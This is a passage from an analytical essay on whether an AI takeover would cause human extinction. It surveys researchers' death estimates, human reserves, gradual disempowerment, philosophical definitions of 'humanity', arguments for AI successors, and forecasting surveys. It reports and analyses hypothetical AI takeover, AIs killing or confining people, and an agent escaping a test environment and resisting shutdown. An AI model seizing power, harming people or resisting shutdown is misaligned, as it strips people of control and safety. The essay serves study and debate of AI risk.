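- Industry might expand until people could no longer live on Earth. He gives a 25% chance that this kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
- An AI might want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. He gives an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

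The chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. After arguing with readers, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35%.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a similar figure in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He thinks the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths is more like 50% than 99%. These are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort and very speculative. Both think the outcome depends on whether an AI with all the power would have even a slight reason to keep people alive.

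### What it would cost to spare people

If survivors are too insignificant for an AI to notice, saving them would also take very little of its resources. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, move people into them, and then resume expanding. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For a patient AI, the main loss from waiting is that distant galaxies pass out of reach as the universe expands. He puts that loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could ever use. Christiano estimates that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature and on honouring gods they don't believe in.

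Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), replies that an AI would not spare the Earth merely because doing so would take few of its resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send anyone $77 just because he can afford to. This is a good answer to people who think the size of the solar system would protect us from an indifferent AI. Greenblatt and Christiano argue instead that an AI would need to care about people only very slightly to spare them, and that it might well care that much.

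How much an AI must care about people to leave them alive depends on the kind of caring. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), about four billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them is four galaxies. One of Greenblatt's readers points out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might like people and still always prefer the galaxies. Greenblatt answers that by caring he means a willingness to spend a certain share of one's resources, however rich one turns out to be.

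The two kinds of caring lead to different conditions. Let R be everything the AI can use and c the fraction of it that sparing people would cost. An AI that sets aside a share s for people will spare them if

s > c

whereas an AI that values their survival at a fixed amount v will spare them only if

v > c × R

If c is a billionth, an AI that set aside a millionth of its resources would have a thousand times what it needed to spare people. But the second condition gets harder to meet as R grows, so an AI might spare people while it expected to have one star and stop once it expected to have billions of galaxies. Nobody knows which kind of caring, if either, training would produce.

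Competition could also put an AI that spares people at a disadvantage. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An unopposed AI would lose almost nothing by waiting a month. But suppose two rivals had equal industries that doubled every week. If one stopped growing for four weeks to build shelters for people, the other's industry would end up sixteen times as large. Rivalry might therefore prevent a mildly friendly AI from saving anyone.

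### Reasons to spare people

Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough to leave people alive at about 35%. He notes that people give some weight to what weaker beings want, even though nothing guaranteed that they would, and he thinks training for commercial use might produce a little of this care by default. Critics reply that he is generalising from a single example. A reader of Redwood Research's copy of the essay puts the chance at 1%, because developers who could instil the right kind of care would probably have prevented the takeover. That objection is strong if developers have to instil care deliberately, but much weaker if training on human data produces a little of it anyway.

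An AI might also spare people in order to trade with them. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that this does not make trade better than theft. If a family's work is worth $10 a day to an AI and solar panels on the family's land would earn it $100, the AI does better by taking the land. Horses were in this position after cars arrived, when their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay.

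Greenblatt therefore puts more hope in deals between the AI and other parties. An AI might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humanity alive. It might also engage in "acausal trade", in which parties who cannot communicate each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. For instance, a distant civilisation that had kept control of its own AIs might reward an AI that spared the people who made it. Greenblatt thinks it about 75% likely that trade would provide enough incentive, provided the AI cares about such deals and nobody offers more for something else. Soares has called one version of the idea "mumbojumbo". Others object that the trading partners might prefer a frozen copy of humanity, or a zoo. It is hard to have much confidence in any estimate, because it depends on the preferences of beings that nobody has observed.

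An AI might keep people alive because they are useful, but this reason is stronger during a takeover, while the AI still needs workers and allies, than afterwards. Greenblatt points out that coups kill surprisingly few people. One reader answers that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI would not. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* agrees that superintelligent AIs would have no use for people in the long run, but treats this as partly good news. Factory-farmed animals suffer because they are useful, and an AI that kept people without needing anything from them would have no such reason to treat them badly.

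### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are not reassured

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have to care about people in just the right way for people to fare well. If it picked up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end, or it might govern by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also edit people to suit its other preferences, much as kind people might edit parasites out of nature, or decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

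They offer these as examples, not predictions, because they expect an AI to simply kill everyone. The most plausible story they know in which people live on appears in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*. In that story, an AI keeps records of the people it killed and sells a copy to distant aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares the title of their book to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend's life but leave them paralysed.

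Most of their examples are of people living badly, which shows that survival would not be enough but is not evidence that extinction is more likely. The poison analogy works well as a warning but less well as a forecast if Greenblatt is right, because the friend would then have roughly an even chance of living.

A commenter on Soares's post also complained that most people care more about whether their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies, so telling them they will almost certainly die would be deceptive if it were false. Soares agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he considered that outcome unlikely. He added that he had not thought much about the alternatives, such as an alien zoo or a small future on an asteroid, and was not arguing against them with high confidence.

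Part of this disagreement is about words. Soares would not count people as surviving if an AI replaced them with an improved imitation. Greenblatt counts people as alive if they willingly have their minds copied into a computer, although *Homo sapiens* would be extinct if nobody else were left.

### A reserve

Life on a reserve could be very good. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which AIs keep nearly all of the reachable universe and leave humanity a sliver of it. Superintelligent technology would let people do a great deal with that sliver, and Greenblatt thinks an AI could give people even a whole star and lose almost nothing. But people could never grow as powerful as the AIs, because thinking takes matter and the AIs would own nearly all of it. In the very distant future, after the stars have burned out, people would also run short of energy sooner than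 they otherwise would have.

Humanity could not recover as long as the AIs were stronger and wanted to stay in charge. Whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much it matters that humanity would lose the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares call humanity's confinement to a "terrarium" a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Someone who cares only about people alive today and their grandchildren might see little wrong with it.

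A reserve might also not last. One reader calls the arrangement very fragile, because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out and one that valued them slightly more would share power with them. If there were a 1% chance each century that the AIs changed their minds, the reserve would have even odds of ending within about 6,900 years. AIs that could keep their values fixed might preserve it indefinitely, but then people could not hope that the AIs would ever decide to free them.

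### A gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control without any AI trying to take it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income pays for labour.

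If AI did nearly all the work, people would lose their wages and much of their power as consumers, and strikes would achieve nothing. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, and the companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not.

People might live comfortably throughout such a takeover. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the human share of it fell to 1%, people would be ten times as rich as before but control almost none of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if people could no longer afford necessities, for instance because AI businesses had bid up the price of land and energy.

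This would not be annihilation even in the military sense, because no opponent would have destroyed anything. No one would be hunting people or guarding them. People would be unable to regain control because they would have nothing left to bargain with, and because any country that tried to put them back in charge would fall behind the others.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that this would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Handing decisions to AI does not show that people have lost those means. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, similarly treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than an individual user's loss of control. A country with no human engineers or civil servants left would find it much harder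 to stop using AI than a person who relies too much on a chatbot would.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled when a third of jobs still needed people, those workers could strike, and their governments would still need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction, and *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* considers it unlikely that people would survive it for long. That conclusion needs a further argument. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone, which is only about 4% of the energy people use today. Growing food takes much more than that, but a far richer economy could easily keep everyone alive, so survival again depends on whether anything with power would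 care enough to do so.

### Rule that people would endorse

Suppose instead that people knowingly handed power to AIs and were glad of it afterwards. Greenblatt does not call it a takeover when AIs gain power through deals with people and mostly keep their side of them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* assumes that superintelligence will govern any lasting human future, even if people succeed in aligning it. On that view, being governed by AI would not in itself be a sign that things had gone wrong.

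People would have lost control only if they could not take the power back. Sienicki and Sienicki would call that permanent disempowerment, however prosperous everyone was. It would be an existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense only if it also destroyed most of the expected value of the future, which might not happen if the AI ruled well. The danger is that people could not correct a mistake they noticed only later.

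People's approval would also be poor evidence that the arrangement was good if the AI had caused that approval. Greenblatt counts an AI rewiring everyone's brains to approve of it as equivalent to death. Ordinary persuasion by a much more intelligent system would be harder to judge. It would help to know whether people had agreed before the AI could influence them, and whether they could still refuse.

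### What follows for arguments about AI risk

RAND's finding that it would be very hard to kill everyone is a good objection to claims about extinction but not to claims about permanent loss of control, because an AI could control the world's industry and armies without reaching every remote island. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20%. On Greenblatt's figures, there would be a 5% chance of extinction and a 15% chance that people survived under AI rule. Proof that AI could never kill everyone would reduce the 5% to zero, but the chance of a takeover would still be 20%.

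An AI agent escaping from a test environment or resisting shutdown is some evidence that people might lose control of more capable systems. Anyone who concludes from this that humanity would go extinct also has to explain why the AI would kill everyone or let them die, and why it would have no reason to spare them.

Greenblatt thinks people should make much the same decisions whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, since it would be terrible either way. That seems right for deciding whether to try to prevent a takeover, but the chance of extinction matters more when preventing one would raise the risk of nuclear war. If a takeover would kill about 50% of people, as Greenblatt expects, then someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today would consider it less bad than the largest war Xia and colleagues modelled, which kills about 80%.

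## Replacement of humanity by AI successors

If an AI killed every member of *Homo sapiens* and kept running, most people would say that humanity was extinct. But some of the philosophers who have written most about existential risk define "humanity" broadly enough to include machines, and on the broadest of their definitions humanity would have survived. People who think nobody could recover from a takeover argue that the AI would still be there, but on a broad definition its survival would also mean that humanity was not extinct.

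### Who counts as human

Bostrom (2013) uses "humanity" to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) uses "human" for members of *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants "with at least comparable moral status", biological or not. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Ord's "humanity" would include any new kinds of moral agent (beings that can act on moral reasons) that people gave rise to.

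These definitions work well for gradual change. Bostrom argues that turning into a new species need not be a catastrophe, because what people have reason to value does not depend on the biological concept of a species. But his definition also seems to cover an AI that kills everyone.

Torres brings this out with a minimal definition of extinction. Humanity has gone extinct if there were tokens of the type "humanity" at one time, T1, and there are none at a later time, T2. A type is a kind of thing and its tokens are the individual examples, so each dog is a token of the type "dog". With Bostrom's meaning of "humanity", the argument goes like this:

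1. At T1 there are 8.3 billion people, all of them tokens of "humanity".
2. Someone builds a superintelligent AI. It comes from Earth and it is intelligent, so if it also counts as life, it is a token of "humanity" too.
3. The AI kills every member of *Homo sapiens*.
4. At T2 there are no people, but the AI is still running, so at least one token remains.
5. Human extinction has therefore not occurred.

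The second step is the easiest to dispute, since one can deny that a computer program is alive. That step is harder to establish on Greaves and MacAskill's definition, because the AI would have to be a descendant of humanity and its interests would have to matter about as much as a person's. The choice of T2 also matters. If the AI killed the people who maintained its hardware and broke down ten years later, humanity would from then on be extinct on every definition.

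Torres adds that on the broad reading the killing would be more like genocide than omnicide, because one "human", the killer, would survive. Torres does not recommend describing the murder of everyone on Earth this way, and it would be bizarre to do so. But the example shows that two people who both want to prevent "human extinction" may want different things, depending on how broadly they define "human". Bostrom could still call the outcome an existential catastrophe, which need not involve extinction.

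How the definitions classify a world without people depends on what is left running in it:

| What remains | Species definition | Greaves and MacAskill | Ord | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unconscious AI that only makes paperclips | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct | Survives |
| An unconscious AI that acts on moral reasons | Extinct | Probably extinct | Survives | Survives |
| A conscious AI whose interests matter as much as a person's, but which ignores moral reasons | Extinct | Survives | Extinct | Survives |
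| Conscious copies of human minds in computers | Extinct | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The table assumes that each AI counts as life and as a descendant. The second row includes "probably" because many philosophers, though not all, think a being without consciousness has no moral status.

### Terminal, final and normative extinction

One way to avoid arguing over a single word is to use several. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes three kinds of extinction:

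- **Terminal extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- **Final extinction:** *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction:** Humanity has successors, but they lack something that they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Torres applies these terms to a standard example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which kills everyone because their bodies contain useful atoms. This would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI would be humanity's successor, so Torres calls the killing a technological case of parricide. It would also be normative extinction, because a world of paperclips contains nothing that most people would think worth having.

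If the AI were conscious and enjoyed its existence, someone who thinks only consciousness matters would say that normative extinction had not occurred, but someone who thinks successors ought to be kind would say that it had, because of how the AI came to power. Speakers therefore can't apply the term until they have said what successors ought to be like.

"Successor" would also work better with a narrower definition that covers only what people turn into or create. Torres counts anything that comes after us. That would include rats, so final extinction would require the death of almost everything on Earth.

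Torres accuses many transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond human biology, of caring only about final and normative extinction. Bostrom's remarks on species suggest that he attaches no special value to *Homo sapiens* as such, but someone can hold that view and still object to an AI killing 8.3 billion people.

### Whether humanity is more than living people

A definition of humanity can also be narrower than the biological one. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns describes three cases in which she thinks humanity is over even though people are still alive. In "Last Man Standing", a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In "The Stupid Virus", an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason. In "Hell on Earth", everyone leads a wretched life, for instance under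 a totalitarian world government.

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She includes the body because she does not accept that humanity could continue without a single person. A definition based only on what people can do, such as reasoning, making art and living well, might seem to fit these cases, but it would allow humanity to continue as an AI that did all of that, or as copies of everyone's minds in computers. On her account, it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct and leave nothing behind.

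To explain why bodies would matter even if machines could do the same things, she draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished what matters from the point of view of the cosmos from what matters to us. Who writes music may not matter from the cosmic point of view, but people feel kinship with their own kind, and it matters to them that humans write it. She also compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. To extend her comparison, replacing the trees with machines that gave the same shade would not preserve the forest.

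Her treatment of AI is more convincing than her treatment of suffering. If everyone's life became wretched for ten years and then improved, her definition would seem to imply that humanity had gone extinct and come back. It would also imply that an AI that killed everyone during those ten years had not caused human extinction, because humanity was already extinct. It seems clearer to say that humanity would survive in a terrible condition, which would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. An AI that kept people on a miserable reserve would have disempowered them without making them extinct.

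### The dispute over worthy successors

People who would welcome AI successors want those successors to have value of their own, unlike an AI that only makes paperclips. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, holds symposia on what he calls a "worthy successor". According to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he means an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it to decide the future of life instead of humanity. In September 2025 he made his case in New York to an audience that included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who attended, describes the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compares consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thinks people should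 consider letting AI carry the flame instead if it could take it much further and have experiences better than any person could imagine.

The philosopher Derek Shiller gave a more formal version in 2017, which both Torres and Finneron-Burns discuss. Shiller argues that if people can provide a much better world for future generations at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so. Artificial creatures might live much better lives than people on the same resources. He concludes that people should arrange their own extinction and leave the resources to these creatures, though he calls the argument speculative. Because the first premise covers only comparatively small sacrifices, the argument might justify a population choosing to have fewer and fewer children, but not an AI killing everyone.

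Others appeal to family ties, including the economist Robin Hanson, who argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier one and exists because of it, whether or not DNA is involved. Hanson says that culture has driven human evolution more than genes have for hundreds of thousands of years, and that AIs are now inheriting nearly everything in human culture that they can. He grants that a novel is also its author's descendant by this definition, though a less valuable one because it depends so heavily on people to reproduce.

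A reader replied that stretching the word "descendants" to include AIs does not give anyone a reason to care about them. Many people want human descendants because of instinct and tradition, which don't make them want AI descendants, least of all in place of their grandchildren. Hanson's own criteria also count against an AI that kills everyone, because he thinks the descendants most worth indulging include those "who least hurt other descendants".

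Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a method of training AI by trial, error and reward), sees succession to AI as part of the history of the universe. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divided that history into four stages: dust, stars and their planets, life, and now designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed beings can understand and change their own design. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting the fourth stage. He also said it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as part of humanity.

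Patel answered that the choice settles less than it seems to, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He suggested treating AIs as parents treat children, trying to give them good values without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, and suggested that any change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. That condition rules out a violent takeover, but it is hard to reconcile with Sutton's earlier statement, which Torres quotes in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* (2024), that people should not resist succession even though AIs might "displace us from existence".

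Opponents of succession have different reasons. In his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV wrote of a duty "to remain profoundly human" and of a splendour in humanity that no machine can replace. Samuel also rejects succession but finds this answer insufficient, because people have always changed. Farming, for example, changed the shape of their jaws. She argues that value is always value to someone and that people are valuable to themselves, so they need not accept replacement just because a different species would be preferable from some cosmic point of view.

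Samuel's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people have a duty to disappear once something better comes along. It does not show that the interests of AIs count for nothing, because things would matter to a conscious AI too. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on moral standing, warns that the combined interests of AI systems might come to outweigh those of humans. If ten trillion AIs each mattered a thousandth as much as a person, together they would matter as much as ten billion people, which is more than are alive today. Anyone who simply added up interests would therefore put these AIs ahead of everyone alive, even though none of them would be "human" by Greaves and MacAskill's definition.

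A more practical objection is that nobody knows how to check whether a successor is worthy. Torres imagines a world exactly like ours, with the same music, science and evenings at the bar, except that nobody in it has any experiences. Faggella's torch would have gone out in that world, but it would look identical to ours from outside. If people handed the world to machines because of what the machines said and did, they might therefore cause normative extinction by mistake, with nobody left to notice it.

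In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) defend a more modest role for successors. They hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve humanity. But if climate change or an incurable virus were about to end humanity, they argue, a successor might preserve that value and pass it on. Many people who reject Shiller's conclusion could accept this, because the successor would not replace anything people could have kept. Their argument does not support building an AI that might itself cause extinction.

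Some people whom critics call successionists do not want humans replaced. In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander calls it "very bad" for AIs to kill people or override their interests. But he thinks people might plausibly be better off with trustworthy AIs in charge, and compares government to rubbish collection, a service that machines might one day provide better. Such a handover would be a question about disempowerment, since people would still exist.

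### What would be left of humanity

One researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction "on the cosmic level". The researcher thinks the human spirit would live on in AIs because they have learned from human writing. If he is right, an AI that killed everyone would not quite have reduced humanity to nothing.

In the strict sense, annihilation leaves neither people nor anything that could restore them. An AI might keep every book and film ever made, and even prevent what Anders called the "second death", if a machine's records count as remembering. But these records could not bring people back, so *Homo sapiens* would still have been annihilated unless something else remained that could.

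Biological records might be enough to bring humanity back. A person's genome is about six billion letters, or about 1.5 gigabytes, so the genomes of a thousand people would fit on an ordinary hard drive. A thousand is twice the effective population that Franklin thought a species needs to keep its ability to adapt. To produce children from this data, an AI would also need living cells, or some way to make them, and something to serve as a womb, and then it would have to raise the children. Nobody can yet build a human cell from a sequence on a disk. But an AI with frozen embryos, or with far better biotechnology than exists today, might bring people back, in which case humanity would have gone extinct without being annihilated.

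The first children would have no human parents, and whether they continued humanity or only restarted the species would depend partly on what the AI taught them. Finneron-Burns cites a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch and never learns that earlier ones existed. Frick says that in this case the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Books and films could help by connecting the children to the people who lived before them.

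An AI that could restore people might not be willing to. If it had killed everyone to remove a threat, it would have the same reason not to bring them back. Humanity would not be annihilated in the strict sense as long as the embryos lasted, but that would make no practical difference if the AI never used them. An AI that had inherited human values would presumably want to undo the deaths if it could. If it had the means and left everyone dead, that would be good evidence that the human spirit had not lived on in it, however much human writing it had read.

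## What forecasters and public warnings mean by extinction

Most published figures for the risk of "extinction" from AI also count outcomes in which some people survive. In the best-known forecasting tournament on the subject, humanity counted as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. The organisers of a large survey of AI researchers asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question. But several people who warned about AI in September 2026 meant that it could kill everyone.

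### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*. Some of the 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. The Institute offered participants money for accuracy and for persuading others. They debated their forecasts in teams, but few changed their minds.

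Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the Institute also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. The people best at this tended to give lower estimates of every risk.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, although a group of that size might well persist. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction. The tournament counted deaths from a nuclear winter as deaths from nuclear weapons.

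Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Institute, gives these medians for the years to 2100. The last column is the extinction figure divided by the catastrophe figure.

| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
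| Natural causes other than disease | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

### How often a catastrophe would become extinction

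The ratio roughly indicates how likely the forecasters thought it was that a catastrophe that had killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone else, so it corresponds roughly to e in p = c × g × e. The superforecasters' ratio was about ten times as high for AI as for nuclear war, as one would expect if they thought an AI could keep acting against survivors. Their ratio for AI also rises with time, from 1% for the years to 2030, to 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100, perhaps because they thought only a much more advanced AI could reach the last people.

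By the AI experts' figures, three out of four AI catastrophes would leave more than 5,000 people alive, perhaps in places too remote to be worth an AI's effort.

A high ratio need not mean that the forecasters expected something to hunt down survivors. The ratio for natural causes is nearly five times as high as for nuclear war, even though a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact does not pursue anyone. The forecasters may have thought that a natural disaster big enough to kill a tenth of humanity might well be big enough to kill almost everyone. They could have reasoned about AI in the same way.

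Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median forecast for catastrophe can also mislead, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.1%. The first thinks half of all catastrophes would end in extinction, and the other two think 1% would. The medians are 2% and 0.1%, so dividing them gives 5%, which none of the three believes. It would be better to calculate each person's ratio and then take the median.

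Some extinctions would not count as catastrophes, which require the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. An AI that reduced the population to a few thousand over a century might never kill that many people that quickly.

The ratio also depends heavily on whose forecasts are used. Among the 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, the medians for AI were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of about 5% instead of 18%. According to a reader's comment on the Institute's announcement, the experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20%, so their ratio for nuclear war was probably at least 3%.

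The individual forecasts behind the medians also varied enormously. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, nine in ten forecasts for extinction from AI lay between about one in a million and 37%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the individual answers, finds that the comparison with nuclear war can reverse. At the fifth percentile, among the most optimistic people who did not answer zero, the estimated risk of extinction was about seven times as high for nuclear war as for AI.

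The participants were also not a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on these risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and readers have suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to arguments about the end of the world. The higher ratio for AI is therefore some evidence that informed people in 2022 expected fewer survivors from an AI catastrophe than from a nuclear one, but it does not measure e.

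### What has changed since 2022

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures predate the recent boom in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so the scores don't show whose view of 2100 to trust.

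In April and May 2023 the Institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks reading and debating. This time the outcome they forecast was an "existential catastrophe", defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. According to the Institute's summary, the concerned group's final median forecast was 20% by 2100, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

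Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive this century. But they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

The Institute then asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. The medians were 40% and 30%. The gap between the groups shrank from more than 150-fold to a third because the question had changed. The typical sceptic gave AI a substantial chance of going badly within a thousand years, but almost no chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100.

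The newest figures come from the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey it carried out in May and June 2026. Experts gave the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

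These forecasts are of catastrophe, not extinction, so they show that experts expect faster progress to be more dangerous, but not how many people they expect to survive. The Institute did use the better method for a different ratio, dividing each expert's figure for an AI catastrophe by the same expert's figure for a catastrophe from any cause. The median was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

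Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have made estimates closer to extinction itself. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in March 2026 they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. Another Metaculus question, by lbiii (2024), uses the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people, and its forecast has stood at 2%. On a related question, forecasters gave a 22% chance that, if the population fell below 400 million by 2100, humanity would go extinct within 20 years of that fall. They estimated this conditional probability directly, which avoids dividing medians. The question covers every cause, so there are no separate figures for AI and nuclear war.

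### Surveys of AI researchers

Far more people have answered surveys, but usually about a broader outcome. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading venues in the field. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The versions differed in the cause they named:

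| Cause named in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future advances in AI, with a limit of 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The answers are somewhat inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together, yet the people asked about loss of control gave higher figures. Since Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the wording is the most likely explanation. Perhaps naming a specific danger made it easier to imagine. Adding a limit of 100 years hardly changed the answers. Either the researchers surveyed thought nearly all of the danger lay within a century or they did not pay much attention to the time limit.

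For another question, researchers had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five kinds of outcome. The worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Both the assumption and the broader category should have made this figure higher than the others, but the mean was well below 16.2%. Dividing 100% between good and bad outcomes may have lowered it.

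Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she included disempowerment because she was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people were still alive. She acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low, because some respondents described other outcomes in their comments. A researcher who answered 5% could have meant 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. The survey therefore does not show that AI researchers see a 5% chance of everyone dying.

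Critics have also suggested that people who say 5% mean something far smaller, and there is some evidence for this. In a separate study, college graduates' estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the researchers gave them examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for odds instead of percentages. Grace replies that someone who thought the risk was one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right, though it does not show that 5% is a careful estimate. She adds that the median was 5% even among researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so it does not depend on a few people who were already worried.

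The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) slightly reworded the first version of the question for people attending a talk at Harvard. Before hearing the speakers, this self-selected audience gave a median answer in the 40% to 60% range. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. One of them put extinction alone below 10% but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility.

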